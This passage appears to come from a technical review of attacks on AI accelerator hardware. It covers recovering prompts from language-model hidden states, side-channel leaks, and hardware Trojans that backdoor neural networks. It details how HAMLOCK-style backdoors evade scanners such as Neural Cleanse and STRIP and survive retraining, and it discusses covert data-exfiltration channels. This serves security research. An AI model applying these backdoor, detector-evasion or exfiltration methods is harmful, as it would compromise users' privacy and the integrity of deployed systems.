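At each layer, a language model computes a hidden state, which is a list of *d* activations, for every token. In most current models, this state depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it. An attacker can therefore recover the prompt from left to right.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes how to recover a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The attacker first runs every token in the vocabulary through the model as if it were the whole prompt. The token whose hidden state matches the first observed state must be the first token. The attacker then tries each possible second token after it, compares again, and continues to the end of the prompt. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a prompt of *N* tokens, this takes at most *V*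 × *N* trials instead of $V^N$. With Llama 3's 128,256-token vocabulary and a 50-token prompt, that is 6.4 million trials instead of about $10^{255}$.

The team reduced the number of trials further, to about 100 per token, by letting a language model suggest likely next tokens first. A 50-token prompt then took around two minutes instead of many hours.

One test of an attack that recovers prompts from intermediate computations used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. On Gemma, the attack recovered every prompt exactly at every layer tested. On Llama, it did so up to layer 16, then recovered 99.9% of prompts at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Small trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Most failures involved unexpected characters such as line breaks, where the search accepted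 a wrong token before reaching the right one.

The attacker needs the model's weights, and their calculation must closely match the original. An exact match is unrealistic because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The team therefore accepted any token whose state came close enough. A chip's designer probably has an advantage because they can run the trials on their own copy of the chip.

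It may matter little if the designer doesn't know the order in which the accelerator stores the activations. Thomas and colleagues also tested the attack after shuffling the values within each hidden state and then the order of the states, as some privacy schemes do. They cancelled out the first shuffle by sorting the values in the candidate and observed states before comparing them, and handled the second by comparing each candidate with all the remaining states. The attack still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack also works against various defences that add noise.

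Like hidden states, the KV cache can reveal a prompt. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), research on the KV-Cloak system showed that an inference provider can recover a prompt from a single layer's cache, because each entry corresponds to one token. Since the accelerator keeps rereading this cache, a designer who controls the load engine or the interconnect would have many chances to copy it.

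### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this holds for a broad class of language models. Let $r(s; \theta_T)$ be the final hidden state of the last token of prompt *s*, in a model with weights $\theta_T$ after *T* training steps. Then, with probability one,

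$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$$

The theorem applies to transformers that process text from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their activation functions must be analytic, which is a strict form of smoothness. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and run for a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

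The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the weights. Because all the components are analytic, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights have no chance of falling in the zero-volume set, and the proof shows that training doesn't move them into it.

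Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that two states differ, but not by how much, and a chip works with numbers of limited precision. They name quantisation as a way to produce collisions, in which two prompts share one state. Collisions must exist on a real chip because there are more possible prompts than states. A state of 2,048 values at 8 bits each can take $2^{16384}$ forms, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more prompts than that once prompts reach 966 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so sensible ones may still each have a unique state.

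Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. For two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

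The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the same left-to-right search but picks candidates using gradients. On GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt, and an older gradient-based method recovered nothing.

### Quantisation, noise and partial access

SIPIT also worked on models with quantised weights. With 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking an average of about two minutes on Mistral and nine on Llama. These tests left the activations unquantised, though many accelerators quantise those too.

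Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT can tolerate limited noise in the activations. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same preceding tokens. If noise shifts each observed state by less than Δ/2, SIPIT still finds the right token, because the true token's state remains the closest to the observed one.

The bound can be applied to quantisation. Rounding to a step size *s* moves each value by at most *s*/2, so it moves a state of *d* values by at most $(s/2)\sqrt{d}$. Recovery is therefore certain if

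$$s < \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 values per state, and the square root of 4,096 is 64. If we use 0.62, the smallest distance found at the model's last layer, as a rough stand-in for Δ, the guarantee requires a step below 0.01. An 8-bit format that covers values from −5 to 5 has a step of about 0.04, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In practice, the attack may well succeed with much coarser steps, because the bound covers the worst case, in which all the rounding errors are as large as possible and point towards the wrong token. Rounding is also predictable, unlike random noise. An attacker who designed the chip knows its number format and can round their own candidates in the same way, so rounding hurts them only where two tokens end up with identical values.

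Missing states are a bigger obstacle, because both search methods need the states of all tokens at one layer. The theorem implies that the last token's state identifies the whole prompt, but an attacker who has only that state can't check guesses one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

The designer of an accumulator may see weighted sums of a state's values instead of the values themselves. Thomas and colleagues prove that a single weighted sum with random weights distinguishes two different states with high probability. This suggests that an attacker may not need every value, but the result may not hold on an actual chip, where the weights are not random and rounding can make close sums equal. Neither team tested an attacker who sees only the few values that pass through one MAC unit.

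### What outsiders have recovered

An outsider who measures a chip's power use or radiation can only estimate values that a designer's circuit can read exactly. Whatever an outsider recovers is therefore roughly a lower bound on what the circuit could read. The designer may still obtain less than the outsider, who has the measuring device in hand, because the designer has to get the data back from the circuit.

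An early example, *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018), measured the power use of an image-recognition accelerator on an FPGA while it processed a network's first layer. The researchers knew the layer's structure but not its weights. In simulation, the convolution circuit accounted for more than 80% of the power that this part of the accelerator used, so the measurements mostly reflected the pixels that circuit was processing.

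An attacker who could only measure the accelerator's power use recovered the outline of a handwritten digit by finding the blank background. An attacker who could first run their own images on the accelerator built a table matching power readings to pixel values and used it to recover finer detail. The reported recognition accuracy for the digits was up to 89%. Small images of single digits are an easy target, but the result showed that power use alone can expose an input.

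In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked the NVDLA accelerator without touching the device. Some cloud providers let several customers share an FPGA, and the customers' circuits draw on the same power supply. When the accelerator does more computation, the voltage drops slightly and signals elsewhere on the chip slow down. The attacker's circuit measured this delay by tracking how far a clock signal travelled along a chain of logic elements.

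The team collected thousands of such measurements from each of 160 randomly generated networks and trained a model to translate them into a list of layers. The model could then recover a network's architecture from the trace of a single inference, with an error rate below 1%. The test traces described in the paper come from the same 160 networks, so an unfamiliar architecture might be harder to recover. The attack didn't recover weights or inputs. A designer who controls the module that receives NVDLA's layer settings would hardly need this attack, since those settings reveal the structure directly.

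Yan and colleagues also list an earlier remote attack on a FINN accelerator that recovered the settings of single layers from 100 runs. It targeted a binary network, whose weights and activations have only two possible values. The listed attacks that recovered weights needed more effort. Those for which the list gives a number of runs took between 10,000 and 60,000, and the attacker needed physical access or a hardware Trojan to get clearer measurements. A malicious load engine would have access to every weight used in an inference after a single run.

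*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered the weights of convolution layers from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. It also cites work that reconstructed the architecture and weights of encrypted models from an accelerator's pattern of memory accesses. The designer of an interconnect can see that pattern even if the data the interconnect carries are encrypted.

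The most detailed outsider attack on a language model so far targets an ordinary processor instead of an accelerator. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a magnetic probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. They recorded the final step, in which the model multiplies its last hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for each token.

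The team made about 2,400 recordings for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". One trained network identified which of the 50 words the model was generating in 97.2% of cases. Another estimated the hidden state and matched it against all 128,256 tokens. It identified the right token 94.3% of the time for words from its training data. For new words, the best version placed the right token among the top 100 in 67% of cases but never among the top five.

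The team then trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the estimated state. They used about 2.6 million prompts, which they ran through the public model in software, so training needed no extra measurements. The decoder's reconstructions contained the sensitive word in 88.7% of cases. This is encouraging for an attacker who has only one state, but the task was narrow. Each example prompt is an instruction to say "hello" followed by one word, and the decoder mainly had to find that word. The team also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a special signal to line up the recordings, but a real attacker would have to do without both.

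Some outsiders need no measuring equipment. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's fast local memory. It affected GPUs from several manufacturers, including Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. The researchers used it to write a program that could reconstruct the answers of a chatbot running on the same machine. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes PromptPeek, an attack that requires only an account with the chatbot service. The attacker submits guesses and uses the order of the server's answers to tell whether a guess begins like another user's stored prompt.

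### Getting the data out

A hidden circuit needs storage and an output channel to leak the data it reads. Both are much easier to provide for a few thousand bits than for complete activations.

In the model from Alhalawani and colleagues' experiment, a realistic example, a hidden state has 2,048 values and the final step uses 8-bit activations, so one state takes up 2,048 bytes (16,384 bits). A 1,000-token prompt produces about 2 megabytes of hidden states per layer. That is almost 16 times the buffer of the small NVDLA version, so a Trojan could not simply store the data there until a good moment to send it.

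A prompt's tokens take up far less space than its hidden states. Seventeen bits are enough to number 128,256 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt fits into 17,000 bits, about 2 kilobytes. A small circuit can't run the search that turns hidden states back into tokens, but it may not need to if the accelerator fetches each token's first activations from a table in memory, because the address it reads identifies the token. If the device's processor looks up these activations instead, the accelerator receives only the activations.

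The table shows how long different leaks would take. The three rates are illustrative assumptions and don't come from measured attacks. The last row assumes a private model of about the same size, with one billion weights at 4 bits each.

| Data to leak | Size in bits | At 1 bit per output token | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers of a 1,000-token prompt | 17,000 | 17,000 tokens | 17 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
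| Its hidden states at one layer | 16.4 million | 16.4 million tokens | 4.6 hours | 16 seconds |
| Its hidden states at all 16 layers | 262 million | 262 million tokens | 3 days | 4.4 minutes |
| One billion weights | 4 billion | 4 billion tokens | 46 days | 67 minutes |

The model's output is the slowest channel for leaking data. A Trojan could hide about one bit each time it nudges the model's choice between two almost equally good tokens. The attacker would have to see the resulting answers, which normally go to the user. If the model runs a public chatbot, the attacker could sign up as a user and receive another person's data in the chatbot's replies, but the Trojan would then have to store that data between requests.

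Main memory has plenty of room and bandwidth for the accelerator to write a copy of the prompt to an unused area, where malicious software on the device could read it and send it over the network. The attack depends on that software, which may not need the Trojan if it can already read the memory. The attack makes more sense where the software can't read the prompt directly, for example because a protected area of the processor handles it.

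An edge accelerator usually has no network connection of its own. In data centres, chips often exchange data directly over fast links, which an outside firm may also design. Broadcom, for example, designed some of the networking for Jalapeño. However, the operator can monitor that traffic and might notice data going to an unexpected destination.

The hidden circuit can leak data through power use even on a device without a network connection. It switches idle logic on and off, and a receiver reads the resulting pattern in the power use. The receiver has to be close to the device or on the same chip, as the sensor in the Mercury attack was. A designer who sells a million phones can't keep a probe near each one, so this channel is better suited to targeting one important device than to mass surveillance.

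None of these experiments demonstrates a full attack, in which a circuit hidden in an accelerator lets an attacker recover a readable prompt. Thomas et al. and Nikolaou et al. took hidden states from software. Wei et al. consider attackers on an accelerator's design team and suggest that a Trojan could monitor power use, but they measured it with an oscilloscope. Yan et al. built a sensor circuit but didn't hide it inside the accelerator. They read its measurements through the board's own processor, access that a Trojan in someone else's product wouldn't have.

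## Attacks shown in simulation and circuit estimates

Researchers can study an attack on an accelerator without building the chip. They run the neural network in software, change the values that a malicious circuit would change, and count the wrong answers. To estimate the circuit's area, power and delay, they write a hardware description of it and run that through a synthesis tool. Much of the evidence on malicious accelerators comes from these two methods. Both are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions about the chip.

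### Finding the neurons that matter

The attack that Clements and Lao published in 2018 is, by their account, the first hardware Trojan attack on neural networks. The attacker picks one image that the device should misclassify and has to decide which neurons in a hidden layer to change. Clements and Lao borrowed a tool from attacks on inputs, the saliency map, which scores pixels by their influence on the answer. They computed the map for the neurons of a hidden layer instead. If any wrong answer will do, neuron *i* gets the score

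$$S_i = \beta_p\,\lvert d_{p,i}^{-}\rvert + \beta_s \sum_{c \neq p} d_{c,i}^{+}$$

Here *p* is the class the network currently chooses, and $d_{c,i}$ is the rate at which the score of class *c* rises with neuron *i*'s output. The minus sign means only falls count, and the plus sign means only rises count. The constants $\beta_p$ and $\beta_s$ weight lowering the score of *p* and raising the scores of the other classes, respectively.

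Suppose that raising neuron 1 lowers the winning score at a rate of 0.6 and raises the other scores at a combined rate of 0.3, while the rates for neuron 2 are 0.2 and 0.9. With both constants at 1, the neurons' totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so the attacker raises neuron 2. With $\beta_p$ at 2, the totals are 1.5 and 1.3, so the attacker raises neuron 1. The attacker repeats this until the answer changes. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker adds a term that rewards raising that class's score.

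Clements and Lao tested this in software on seven-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In their best-known result, changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the MNIST network's fifth layer, or about two of 5,880, was enough for the attack to succeed.

This figure is for an easy version of the attack, in which any wrong answer counted and the activation function, ReLU, set no upper limit on the changed values. The paper's abstract gives it for attacks that force a chosen wrong class, but the detailed results give 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, for that case. Limiting the values also makes the attack much harder. To make the network assign a chosen class to an image of random noise, changing about five neurons in the same layer was enough with ReLU, compared with about 89 with tanh, whose outputs are limited.

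The altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all test images, which isn't very surprising because the simulated Trojan acts only when the chosen image arrives. The hard part is building a circuit that recognises the image from the thousands of values in the preceding layer. Clements and Lao sketched this circuit but didn't synthesise it, so the share of altered neurons has to serve as a proxy for the amount of added hardware. That proxy is reasonable for a chip with the network wired into it. In an accelerator that shares its MAC units, however, a neuron has no circuit of its own, and altering two neurons could require much more logic to identify the right moment to act.

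### A trigger that waits for rare values

A Trojan triggered by one specific image does nothing if the device never receives that image. Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) raise this objection in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* and propose the Input Interception Attack, in which an unusual value inside the network triggers the Trojan. The attacker is the firm that turns a trained model into hardware. It knows the architecture and weights, and the customer gives it some validation images to check its work.

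Odetola and colleagues ran 100 such images through the design and recorded the outputs of one late layer. As a trigger, they chose a range of values between three and four standard deviations from the average, for example 1,833 to 1,943. If any output of the layer falls into this range, the Trojan replaces the next input with an image from its own memory and resets itself. It doesn't change the weights or the arithmetic. The network may well classify the stored image correctly, but the user receives that result instead of one for the image they submitted.

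Out of 1,000 test images, 20 set off the Trojan. On an FPGA, the altered design needed 0.9% more logic cells than the clean one for a digit classifier and 2.1% more for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The delay grew by less than 0.03% in both cases. Odetola and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the Trojan caused. With ten equally common classes, the stored image would have the right label by chance about one time in ten, so 20 swaps would cause roughly 18 errors.

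A trigger rate of 2% seems too high for an attack meant to survive testing. A buyer who tried 100 new images would have about an 87% chance of setting off the Trojan at least once. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy might attribute the errors to the conversion into hardware, but one who compared each answer with the software model's would notice them. The attacker could choose rarer trigger values, but the Trojan would then cause fewer errors later. The attacker also has little control over which image the device misreads, so the method suits sabotage better than, say, getting one person past a face scanner.

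Odetola and colleagues suggest two defences that limit what the designer knows. The customer can distort the validation images before handing them over, which gives the designer misleading statistics, or can hire unrelated firms to design different layers.

### One noise pattern for many models

*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) proposes an attack for a designer who knows nothing about the model. It uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint noise pattern that changes a classifier's answer for most images. A pattern computed on one network often works on others, so the attacker only has to know what kind of task the device performs.

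Sadi and colleagues insert the pattern after the image has left the camera, so a detector at the camera would examine a clean picture. They exploit the fact that convolution is additive. For a filter *f*, an image *x* and a noise pattern *v*,

$$f * (x + v) = f * x + f * v$$

The attack uses the accelerator's accumulator to add noise to an image. It places rows of noise between the rows of the image in memory, repeats each row of the filter, and moves the filter down two rows at a time instead of one. The accumulator then adds the weighted noise to the weighted pixels, which gives the same result as applying the filter to a noisy image. For example, a weight of 3 applied to a pixel of 10 with noise of 2 gives 36, as does 3 × 10 + 3 × 2. This method doubles the number of multiplications in the first layer and doesn't change the number in other layers. Sadi and colleagues chose it because they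 feared that adding the noise on the device's processor, which would take about 150,000 extra additions, might attract attention. That worry seems exaggerated, since a processor that does a billion additions per second would need only 0.15 milliseconds.

They added one pattern to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and ran four networks on them in ordinary software. The pattern's strength was at most 5% of the image's. It changed the network's label for 90.8% of images with AlexNet, 88.9% with VGG-16, 85.3% with GoogLeNet and 84.2% with ResNet-50. These rates include images that the network had already misclassified, so they aren't quite the same as lost accuracy. Random noise of the same strength affected accuracy only slightly.

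In a separate test, Sadi and colleagues simulated a small processor connected to an array of MAC units and ran the altered convolution on it. A script with full control of the system changed the program's machine code, as malware might. They suggest that a hardware Trojan could do the same, but they didn't design one, so the experiment is stronger evidence about a compromised host than about a hidden circuit.

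A designer building the attack into a load engine would have to store the pattern, which takes up about 74 KB at four bits per value. That is more than half of the buffer in the small version of NVDLA, although compression would shrink it because most values are zero. The designer would also need a trigger, because a device that gets more than 80% of its answers wrong would fail even a careless test.

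### How HAMLOCK divides a backdoor

By contrast, HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues released in 2025 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, requires the attacker to have far more access but adds only a tiny circuit. The circuit can be tiny because the altered neural network recognises the trigger, so the circuit only has to read a yes-or-no signal.

Amgain and colleagues consider two kinds of victim. The first downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, then sends it to a malicious hardware firm. The second trains a clean model, and the hardware firm alters it before putting it on the chip. The second victim is worse off in one respect, because nobody inspects the model after the change.

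In the simplest version, the trigger is a square of 3 × 3 pixels in the image, and the signal comes from one neuron in the first layer. The attacker sets all of the neuron's weights outside the square to zero, so that the rest of the image can't influence it. Then the attacker matches the pixels in the square to the remaining weights, with the brightest possible pixel where a weight is positive and the darkest where it is negative. (In a variant, the attacker keeps the pixels and adjusts the weights.)

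With three pixels between 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, the trigger (1, 0, 1) gives the largest possible sum, 0.8. If the attacker sets the bias to −0.7, the trigger produces 0.1, while an ordinary image with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 at those pixels produces −0.39. The circuit can tell the two apart by the sign of the result, which is a single bit.

Amgain and colleagues concede that a defender who examined the first layer closely might notice such a neuron. They therefore designed a second version, in which three neurons in three randomly chosen layers give the signal together. To choose them, the attacker runs 100 clean images through the model, with and without the trigger. The attacker considers only neurons whose removal hardly affects accuracy, picks those that react most strongly to the trigger, and adjusts the signs of their weights to widen the gap between their responses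 with and without it.

The circuit for this version reads the eight exponent bits of each neuron's output, a 32-bit floating-point number. The exponent gives the largest power of two that does not exceed the number's size, so 6 and 7 share an exponent while 40 has a larger one. Comparing exponents is therefore a simple way to check that a value is large. The Trojan acts only if all three neurons' outputs exceed their thresholds.

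A second circuit then changes the answer by increasing the exponent of one logit. Each increment doubles the logit's magnitude, and the attacker chooses an increase that should raise it above all the others. This works for positive logits, but a larger exponent makes a negative logit more negative, and the published description of the circuit doesn't cover that case.

### Success rates and lost accuracy

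Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each altered model lost compared with the clean one. The ranges for one neuron cover the variants with adjusted pixels and adjusted weights.

| Images and model | Accuracy loss, one neuron | Accuracy loss, three neurons | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons |
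|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 96.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2 | 100% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.2–1.7 | 1.8 | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3–1.1 | 1.3 | 100% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.3–2.6 | 2.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.9–2.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 97.0% |

Without the malicious hardware, at most 0.6% of the triggered images received the attacker's label. The three-neuron version still works fairly well for an attacker with little data. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the attack succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had five images instead of 100, and 98% of the time with 500 images.

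The accuracy losses on ImageNet are large enough to matter. A customer who trained a model to 71.6% accuracy and received a device that ran it at 69% would see 260 extra errors in 10,000 images. It is hard to say whether the customer would become suspicious, because quantisation often reduces accuracy too, and a dishonest supplier could blame the loss on that.

The high success rates also depend on a clean trigger. The researchers pasted the square into image files with exact pixel values and didn't test a sticker on a real road sign. A camera would capture the sticker at some angle and in some light, and the signal from the chosen neurons would be weaker.

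Another gap is that HAMLOCK is meant for edge devices, but many accelerators for such devices compute with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. The one-neuron version needs only a sign bit and should be easy to adapt. The other version compares exponents, so the attacker would need a substitute, such as checking the highest bits. Quantisation also leaves less room for an unusually large value.

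### Why the model passes inspection

Most backdoor detection tools look for wrong answers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that makes a model assign one label to many images. Such a patch exists in an ordinary backdoored model. In HAMLOCK's model, the trigger excites one to three neurons, but these have little effect on the later layers, so Neural Cleanse has no wrong label to find.

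Neural Cleanse and a second model scanner, MNTD, flagged none of the altered models. They didn't flag any of the comparison models either, which contained DFBA, a recent backdoor that works entirely in software. The difference appeared with two tools that watch a model's internal behaviour to spot triggered images. They caught between 81% and 100% of the images with DFBA's trigger. For HAMLOCK they did no better than guessing. In the worst case for the attacker, one tool flagged 26.6% of the triggered images, but it also flagged 27.5% of the clean ones. (The paper's text gives 12.4% as the highest detection rate, which its own detailed results contradict.)

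These tests fairly refute the idea that a model scan is enough. HAMLOCK's altered model may still be recognisable, because the tools were built to find something it doesn't contain. A tool that searched for neurons with nearly all their weights at zero might find the one-neuron version quickly.

Amgain and colleagues also tested two tools, STRIP and BBCaL, that need only inputs and outputs. These matter more to a buyer because they can be used on the finished device. STRIP disturbs an image and checks whether the label stays suspiciously constant. Both tools did little better than guessing on the simulated device. But they also failed against DFBA in nearly every case, so the tools' weakness may explain the result as much as the attack's strength does.

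Retraining didn't remove the backdoor, even when the defenders had examples of the real trigger. The one-neuron version kept its 100% success rate, and the three-neuron version never fell below 89.5%. Retraining works by correcting wrong answers, and the altered model gives the right answer even for triggered images, so it doesn't push the signalling neurons back to normal.

### The size of the circuit, and the tests nobody ran

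Amgain and colleagues used a commercial tool to synthesise the circuits for an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. The one-neuron Trojan takes up about 71 square micrometres and the three-neuron version about 100, the area of a square 0.01 millimetres on each side. The table compares these areas with those of the accelerators in which the Trojans would be hidden.

| Accelerator for | Clean area (µm²) | Extra area, one / three neurons | Clean power (mW) | Extra power, one / three neurons |
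|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.6 | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.7 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | under 0.01% / under 0.01% | 186.7 | under 0.01% / 0.01% |

The Trojan is the same size in each row, so the percentages depend mostly on the host accelerator. VGG-16 is a much larger network than LeNet, but its accelerator is smaller because the designers made it reuse the same circuits. The abstract's figure of "as low as 0.01%" is for the most favourable host, and 3.39% extra power is not obviously negligible.

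The estimate for the three-neuron version may also be a little low. The simplified circuit in the paper compares all three neurons at once. An accelerator that computes one layer after another never holds the three values at the same time, so the Trojan would have to store the earlier matches. This needs only a few bits of storage, but it also needs logic to detect when each of the three values is present. Amgain and colleagues respond that the attacker controls the compiler and can send the chosen neurons to the infected units. This is plausible for a firm that supplies both the chip and its software, but it makes the compiler a third thing the attacker must control.

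They don't report any tests for hardware Trojans on the altered designs, on the grounds that such tests would fail. They argue that a tester who tries many inputs is unlikely to hit the rare internal state that activates the Trojan, and that a tester who measures power or timing would have to find a difference smaller than the normal variation between chips. Both arguments are sensible, and the first is quite strong, but the claim that the Trojan is practically impossible to detect remains a prediction. The claim also covers only tests of a circuit's behaviour. Someone who reads the circuit description would instead have to ask why a comparison in the first layer is connected to a logit.

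Amgain and colleagues also tested a two-part trigger. The attack succeeded every time when squares appeared in both lower corners of the image, and never when only one square did. The extra area was 0.06%. They also describe triggers that activate after a certain order of images or a certain number of inferences, but give no results for them.

### Wearing out the multipliers

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) shows that an attacker can damage an accelerator without adding any logic, by swapping wires so that its multipliers age faster. A multiplier consists largely of full adders, small circuits that add three bits. Swapping an adder's inputs doesn't change the result, since 1 + 1 + 0 equals 1 + 0 + 1, but it does change which transistors the adder uses.

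The attack depends on how PMOS transistors, one of the two types in ordinary digital chips, age. A PMOS transistor conducts when its input is 0, and the longer it spends in that state, the more slowly it switches in later years. Some inputs to an adder are 0 more often than others, so the attacker can choose the order of the wires to concentrate the wear on a few transistors. This slows the paths through the multiplier that contain them.

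An adder's three inputs can be connected in six ways. Heidary and Joardar tried all six for the adders on the slowest paths, simulated years of ageing for each, and kept the most harmful arrangement. The attacker has to know the circuit and roughly how often its inputs are 0, but doesn't need to know anything about the AI model. The multiplier still computes correctly on the day of delivery, so it passes every functional test then.

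Heidary and Joardar simulated the circuits in a 22-nanometre process. Rewiring the slowest path added 29% to the delay after four years in one common 8-bit multiplier design and 48% in another, compared with normal ageing. Chip makers leave a safety margin, or guard band, for ageing. Even with a margin for four years of normal ageing, the first design's results arrived too late for about 3% of all possible input pairs after four years. Rewiring all the paths raised this share to 16%, and to 35% for a 16-bit multiplier.

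They then introduced such errors into AI models running in software. Accuracy stayed flat while the safety margin absorbed the extra delay, then fell steadily. With fully rewired 8-bit multipliers, the image classifier Darknet lost 55 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 after four years. The average loss was about 51 points for image classifiers and 26 for a network that classifies chemical compounds.

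The attack also affected BERT, an early transformer that analyses text, but less severely. Its accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell by about 15 points. The task has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time, which hides part of the damage. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks. BERT doesn't write text, so the experiment doesn't show how such errors would affect a chatbot, where one wrong word can influence all the words after it.

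The assumption about the safety margin is the weakest one here, at least if the attacker is a designer. Heidary and Joardar set the margin according to how the untouched multiplier ages. A foundry's customer could do that, but a customer who licenses the multiplier has only the rewired version. If that customer carefully analyzed how the rewired version ages, they would predict the longer delays and set a wider margin. The chip would then be slower than it needs to be, but it wouldn't start making mistakes. The attack works best against companies that apply a standard margin without such an analysis.

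The timescale also limits what the attacker gains. The attacker can't aim the damage at a particular victim or moment, and many phones are out of use after four years, though cars and industrial equipment last much longer. Trojans that alter weights can also produce a gradual decline, and *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* demonstrates six of them on an FPGA.

### From computed results to real chips

None of these studies reports results from an ASIC manufactured with the malicious circuit inside. Synthesis estimates are made before layout, which sets the positions of the gates and the lengths of the wires between them. In HAMLOCK, the signalling neurons and the logit may sit far apart on the chip, and a long wire adds delay and is easier to see than a hundred square micrometres of gates. Real chips also differ from one another and run at varying temperatures and voltages. This variation is critical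 for the wear attack, because its results rest on a formula for ageing and nobody has aged a rewired chip. An FPGA prototype, such as the one on which Ahmed and colleagues ran their attack on FINN, can show that the logic works at full speed, but not how much a Trojan would stand out in a custom chip.

The models are small by current standards. The largest have fewer than 150 million weights, while language models for phones have a billion or more. Nearly all the attacked models choose one label from a fixed list, so an attacker who controls a single logit controls the whole answer. In a language model, the same control decides one token out of hundreds. An attacker could still do harm with one token, for instance by changing "safe" to "unsafe", but the circuit would have to act at the right place in text the attacker can't foresee. Larger models also tend to run on larger chips, where a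 Trojan of fixed size takes up a smaller share of the area.

Nobody outside the research teams tried to find these circuits. Each team judged how well its own Trojan was hidden, usually by the percentage of extra area or logic, and assumed that a small percentage means a low risk of discovery. That assumption is reasonable for a test that measures a whole chip's power use. The percentage matters much less when an engineer reads the design files, because a circuit of a few dozen gates is as visible in a large design as in a small one if the engineer reads that part.

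## Attacks run on working programmable chips

Researchers can test a malicious accelerator on an FPGA, a programmable chip, without paying for a custom chip. They add a circuit to the design, load the result onto a board and run the victim's model on it. Warnecke and colleagues altered a commercial accelerator this way to swap a few weights of one particular model. Ahmed and colleagues altered a compiler that generates accelerators, and their circuit changes the logits instead of the weights. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six Trojans that tamper with weights. On an FPGA, they cut a small classifier's accuracy to as low as 15.2% and needed at most 136 extra logic cells.

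### Planting a dormant circuit

Warnecke and colleagues use a self-driving car as their example. The attacker wants the car's road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever the sign carries a certain pattern. The attack has four stages, and in the first, someone adds a circuit to the accelerator's design files.

The attack targeted the DPU, the Xilinx core described earlier. Xilinx, now part of AMD, publishes the core's circuit description in encrypted form. Other researchers have broken the encryption standard, IEEE 1735, so an outsider could decrypt the design, alter it and encrypt it again. The attacker could therefore be someone at the vendor or anyone who handles the files on their way to the device maker.

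The added circuit sits in the load engine and has a small memory for replacement weights, a comparator that detects certain addresses, and a switch between the genuine and stored data. It contains no information about any model yet, so the accelerator behaves like an unmodified one.

### Compressing the backdoor

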